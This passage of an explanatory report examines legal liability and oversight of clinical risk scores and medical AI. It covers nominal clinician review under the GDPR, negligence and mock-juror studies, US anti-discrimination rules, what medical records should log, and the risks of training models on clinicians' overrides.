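The hospital should first check which ten recommendations the clinician overrode. If 100 patients scored above the threshold and all ten overrides were among them, she overrode 10% of the recommendations to admit and none of the 900 recommendations to refuse. She may be accepting the recommendations to refuse without reviewing them. Under the ICO's approach, those 900 refusals could be solely automated decisions despite the care she took with the other 100.

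The hospital could also have her judge 200 cases before she sees the score. If she agreed with the score's recommendation in 98% of them, the score would be changing few of her decisions. If she agreed in 85%, give or take five points, it would be changing her decision for roughly one patient in seven. That might still be legitimate, because good evidence can persuade a good doctor. The hospital could test whether she is persuaded or merely deferring by giving her old cases with deliberately wrong scores and counting how many she corrects. The experiments on deference suggest that she would miss some even if she were trying, so a few misses would not make her review nominal.

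Logs of the time the doctor spends on each case would also help, but a patient can obtain hardly any of this evidence. The GDPR requires organisations to demonstrate that they follow the data-protection principles, including lawfulness. An agreement rate of 99% should therefore be enough for a regulator to ask for proof of review, and the hospital should have to supply it. If the hospital kept no record of what the doctor saw before she agreed, her formal authority to disagree would be weak evidence that she made the decision.

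## Negligence, discrimination and the medical record

A patient harmed after a treatment decision usually has to sue for negligence. She must show that a clinician or hospital owed her a duty of care, breached it by giving substandard care, and so caused her injury. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) describes this framework as common to the United States and Germany, and English law is similar. Hospitals rarely dispute that they owe their patients a duty of care, so arguments about a risk score mostly concern breach and causation.

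To decide whether a clinician was in breach, courts compare her with her peers. Under England's Bolam test, care is acceptable if a responsible body of medical opinion supports it and that opinion withstands logical analysis. In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group that explains how English law applies to new technology, published a statement on harm from AI. Clyde & Co applies the statement to medicine in *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) and expects Bolam to remain the central test.

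### Right and wrong scores, followed and overridden

Some low-risk patients will have a blood clot even if every estimate is sound, so a bad outcome does not show that a score was wrong. In the table, a recommendation to give or withhold heparin is "right" if a competent doctor who knew all the available facts would have agreed with it at the time.

| Recommendation | Doctor follows it | Doctor departs from it |
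|---|---|---|
| Right | Probably no breach, even if the patient has a clot or a bleed | Breach if no responsible body of doctors would have made the same choice |
| Wrong | Breach if a competent doctor would have noticed the mistake | Probably no breach, though she may have to explain why she disagreed |

A patient can prove a breach and still lose on causation. If a doctor ignores a sound recommendation to give heparin and the patient develops a clot, the patient must show a more than 50% chance that heparin would have prevented it. If heparin cuts the risk by 52%, as Mittman and Rothberg assumed, it would have prevented about 52 of every 100 clots in untreated patients. With no other evidence to tell these patients apart, all 100 could narrowly prove causation. If the true reduction were 45%, none of them could, although heparin would have prevented 45 of the clots.

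When a doctor follows a wrong score, her liability for negligence depends largely on whether she could have known it was wrong. If the score missed an earlier clot recorded on the first page of the chart, she probably should have noticed. If the fault was hidden in the model, she can argue that she relied on the score reasonably, and Clyde & Co note that the claim against her would then fail. But that argument is harder to make if she doesn't understand the tool well enough to know its limits.

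Doctors may also face claims for failing to use software. The taskforce gives the example of a radiologist who does not use a system that is effective at finding tumours. Such a claim would be stronger if the radiologist had no logical reason for not using it.

### When no clinician reviewed the case

If nobody examined the case, the patient may have no individual clinician to sue. Her claim is then against the organisation that chose the score, built it or refused to pay for care.

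An NHS trust has a duty to its patients that it cannot delegate, so it is unlikely to escape liability by arguing that its software was defective, though it can try to recover any compensation it pays from the developer. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS in England, says in its *Guidance on scheme coverage and liability issues* that patients are far more likely to claim against the NHS organisation that treated them than against the developer. A hospital that sends automatic alerts might have to defend the threshold it chose for sending them, or a rule that suppressed the alert for a patient who then died.

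*Explainability matters* (2025) argues that developers' liability would grow as software reached more decisions without human supervision. But a patient would have to prove that the software was defective and that the defect caused her injury. Because this is hard, she may prefer to sue the doctor or hospital. In the UK, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable for defective products. Software on its own may not count as a product, although a scanner with built-in AI might. The Law Commission plans to review the definition. A 2024 EU directive counts software as a product and is due to cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

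An insurer that stops funding care may face a claim for breach of contract instead of negligence, as UnitedHealthcare does over its use of nH Predict.

Even when a doctor's review is nominal, her signature gives the patient someone to sue. Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto (2025), in *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability*, imagine a clinic that buys accurate software for detecting sepsis and asks its doctors only to check the results. Because checking takes less time than a full assessment, the clinic gives each doctor more patients, and the doctors end up accepting whatever the software suggests. Giorgetti and colleagues warn that such a doctor becomes a "liability sponge" (a term from Elish and Hwang), absorbing blame that belongs to the clinic or the developer. Courts can divide liability among several defendants, but the doctor's share may still exceed her real influence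 on the decision.

### How mock jurors judge a doctor who disagrees

Few courts have ruled on these questions. 4 Pump Court's *The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) said in July that few cases on harm from AI had reached the courts. NHS Resolution says case law has not yet clarified the standard of care for clinicians who use AI. It describes AI in clinical practice as "still relatively novel from a claims perspective" and asks NHS organisations to report potential claims early. Most of the evidence on how juries would assign blame therefore comes from experiments with invented cases.

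In 2023 and 2024, Tacconelli and colleagues surveyed participants about a scenario in which a patient with ovarian cancer came to harm after chemotherapy. The hospital's AI system recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. Each participant saw one of the four versions and rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. The researchers included German physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

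| Dose the patient received | US laypeople (1,202) | German physicians (248) | German laypeople (1,358) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, as the AI advised | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard, against the AI's advice | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Unusual, as the AI advised | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Unusual, against the AI's advice | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

(The article prints 60.07 for one of the physicians' ratings, evidently a misprint for 6.07.)

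Among the Americans, the rating was 0.42 points higher when the AI had recommended the dose the doctor gave, whichever dose that was, and 0.29 points higher when the doctor gave the standard dose. Accepting and rejecting the AI's advice therefore led to similar ratings when it recommended the unusual dose. A doctor who gave the unusual dose when the AI recommended the standard one received neither increase. When the dose given was unusual, German physicians gave the AI's support more weight, while German laypeople gave it almost none.

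Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law need not discourage doctors from using AI. Their results also suggest that the law could discourage doctors from overriding the software, especially when it recommends ordinary care. The effect is modest, since 0.42 points is about a quarter of the typical spread in the ratings. Participants also judged reasonableness without giving a verdict.

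Experiments in radiology also suggest that disagreeing with software carries a legal risk. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study of more than 1,300 people who judged a radiologist for missing a brain bleed or an abnormality in the chest. The researchers varied what participants learned about AI, and they warn that a radiologist who misses something the AI found could fare worse in court than one who misses it without AI.

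A 2026 study tested whether mock jurors' verdicts depend on when a radiologist sees an AI result. In its invented case, AI correctly flagged a brain bleed, but the radiologist judged the scan normal. The patient then received a clot-dissolving drug, which made the bleeding worse, according to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026). Some mock jurors were told that the radiologist had read the scan only after seeing the AI's result, and others that the radiologist had read it both before and after. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 53% sided with the patient when there were two reads. The figure was 22 percentage points higher with one read, according to *When AI Flags a Brain Bleed and the Radiologist Disagrees, Jurors Notice* (2026), which reports 282 participants.

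The second read did not help this patient, because the radiologist missed the bleed both times. Jurors apparently gave the radiologist credit for a more careful process. That gives hospitals a reason to have clinicians judge cases before they see a score, though experiments on automation bias found that this does not reliably prevent errors. The study did not test whether reading the scan twice would help a radiologist with jurors if the AI had also missed the bleed.

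Jurors may also move blame from software to people. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), 199 Americans considered cases that were not specifically medical and divided fault among a victim, the organisation that deployed an AI system, the person who used it and the system itself. About a third of participants assigned some fault to the system. After learning that it was not a legal person and could not bear fault, they often moved that share to the user or the victim. Jurors who did the same in a hospital case could shift blame from the score to the doctor.

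### Discrimination under section 1557

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal funding. This covers most American hospitals and many insurers, but not developers without such funding. A rule from HHS, the US health department (Federal Register, 2024), applies the prohibition to "patient care decision support tools". These include simple charts and scoring systems as well as AI, so the HEART score would count.

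Under section 92.210 of the rule, a hospital must not discriminate through its use of such tools. Since May 2025 it has also had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, sex, age or another protected characteristic, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. The rule does not ban such inputs, and a score that uses age may be justified.

The duty to look for risky inputs would have covered the old kidney equation, which used race, but not Optum's cost model, which did not. The general ban on discrimination still applies to a model like Optum's, but it would be harder to enforce because the bias came from an apparently neutral choice of what to predict.

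In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity. The government's notice in the Federal Register (2026) does not list section 92.210 among the affected provisions and says the rest of the rule remains in force.

A separate change in July 2026 made enforcement less certain. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act prohibits discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes. HHS's Title VI regulations had also covered disparate impact, which means practices with a discriminatory effect but no discriminatory intent. The department removed those provisions without first asking for public comment, according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*. Private individuals have been unable to sue over disparate impact under Title VI since a 2001 Supreme Court decision, according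 to the National Law Review, so only government agencies could enforce those provisions.

The July change did not repeal section 92.210, which appears to remain in force as of December 2026. But section 1557's ban on racial discrimination comes from Title VI, so a hospital could argue that unintended effects no longer count as discrimination under section 1557 either. It is unclear whether HHS would now act against a score like Optum's.

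### What the record should contain

In a negligence claim, the medical record is often the best evidence of whether a clinician reviewed the case or simply accepted the score. A later reader would need to find:

- the score itself
- the version of the model that produced it
- the threshold in force that day
- the time the score appeared on the screen
- who opened it
- what other evidence the clinician considered
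- what she did and why.

Software can log the first five items automatically. NHS Resolution advises organisations to record which version of a tool was in use at any time, because a score recalculated with a newer version may differ from the one the doctor saw. Only the clinician can supply the last two items. NHS Resolution advises recording the reasons for following a recommendation as well as for overriding it.

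Agreement is harder to document convincingly than disagreement, because the action looks the same whether or not anyone thought about it. Suppose a doctor sees a low clot score and decides against heparin. She might write:

> 14:10. Clot score 0.4%, threshold 0.75%, seen 14:02. Walking unaided. No previous clot (asked patient and daughter). Ulcer bled in March, per GP letter; not in score. Heparin likely to do more harm than good. No heparin. Reassess if she becomes bed-bound. Dr Reed

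Or she might write:

> 14:10. Clot risk score reviewed and clinical judgement applied. Low risk. No heparin. Dr Reed

The longer entry is strong evidence of review. It includes a fact the software did not have, which a reader can check in the GP's letter, and a description of what would change the decision. The shorter one would read the same if Dr Reed had never opened the chart. It does not prove she failed to review the case, but it gives her little to rely on in court.

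Even a detailed note is not conclusive. A doctor could add a mention of the ulcer after the patient came to harm, so the log should preserve the original text and the time of every edit. Software that drafts notes could also copy the mention from the letter into an entry that the doctor signs without reading.

### The burden of writing it down

Singh and colleagues estimate that a clinician who manages 200 patients with chronic diseases receives 400 to 600 recommendations a week from decision support software. Recording a response to 500 of them would take about 83 minutes at 10 seconds each. Writing a reason for each response would take more than eight hours at one minute each, and the clinician could otherwise spend that time reviewing cases.

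Singh and colleagues therefore recommend answers that take one or two clicks, such as "patient preference" or "institutional protocol". But the quickest answer to click can become the usual answer whether or not it is true. Templates cause the same problem in written notes. If a doctor has put "clinical judgement applied" in all 300 of their notes, the phrase gives no information about any particular patient. A hospital could instead require a specific written reason for high-stakes decisions and for a random sample of the rest, including cases where the clinician agreed.

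Some doctors worry that a recorded reason will be used against them. In *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025), one physician feared that after she rejected advice because it conflicted with guidelines, someone might ask which ones. Another said of prescribing, "it's still 100% on me".

Federal certification rules for record software have supported some of this logging. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), certified software had to let users give feedback on decision support and export that feedback with the recommendation, the action taken, the user, the date and the location. That list leaves out the threshold, the model version and the other evidence considered. ONC, the federal office that runs the certification programme, later proposed in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* to remove a separate requirement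 for AI "model cards", which describe how a model works. Landi (2026) reports in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* that ONC finalised a much reduced version of its proposals in October 2026. Hospitals buying record software should check which of these functions certification still guarantees.

### Training models on clinicians' overrides

Singh and colleagues, at the company Altitude, propose using logged overrides to improve the models. A clinician who rejects a recommendation and does something else reveals which action she prefers for that patient. Developers already train language models on people's preferences between two answers. Here the preferences would come from experts, and the log could later record what happened to the patient.

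The danger is that the model would also learn from clinicians' mistakes. Suppose software correctly recommends a heart-failure drug, but 35 of 50 doctors send the patient to a specialist because they have never started the drug themselves. A model that gave every doctor equal weight would learn to stop recommending it. Singh and colleagues call this suppression bias, and propose to give each doctor's choices a weight that depends on her skill in that area:

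weight = a + b × skill, where skill runs from 0 to 1

Suppose the 35 doctors have a skill of 0.2 and the other 15 have a skill of 0.9. If a is 0.1 and b is 1, the weights are 0.3 and 1.0, and the drug wins 15 to 10.5. If a is 0.5 instead, the weights are 0.7 and 1.4, and the drug loses 24.5 to 21. The correction therefore works only if the developer chooses suitable values for a and b.

Measuring skill is also difficult. The proposal estimates it partly from how well the current model predicts a doctor's choices, so it could rate a doctor who accepts nearly everything as more skilled than one who correctly spots the model's errors. Singh and colleagues would guard against this by testing the trained model against patients' outcomes and rejecting it if the actions it prefers are associated with worse outcomes. But doctors often treat sicker patients differently, so a worse outcome does not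 by itself show that the doctor chose badly. The researchers acknowledge this problem and say they are still validating the approach.

A mistake could also become permanent. Once the model stops recommending the drug, doctors can no longer accept or reject that recommendation, so the log contains no further evidence that the model was wrong. Singh and colleagues suggest periodically reintroducing recommendations the model has dropped and comparing its advice with clinical guidelines.

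Overrides can reflect discrimination as well as error. For example, a model trained on doctors' decisions about low HEART scores could learn to recommend admission less often for Black and Hispanic patients. Giving more weight to skilled doctors' decisions would not help if those doctors also admitted these patients less often. Singh and colleagues say that their method has no fairness constraint yet and would need one before large-scale use.
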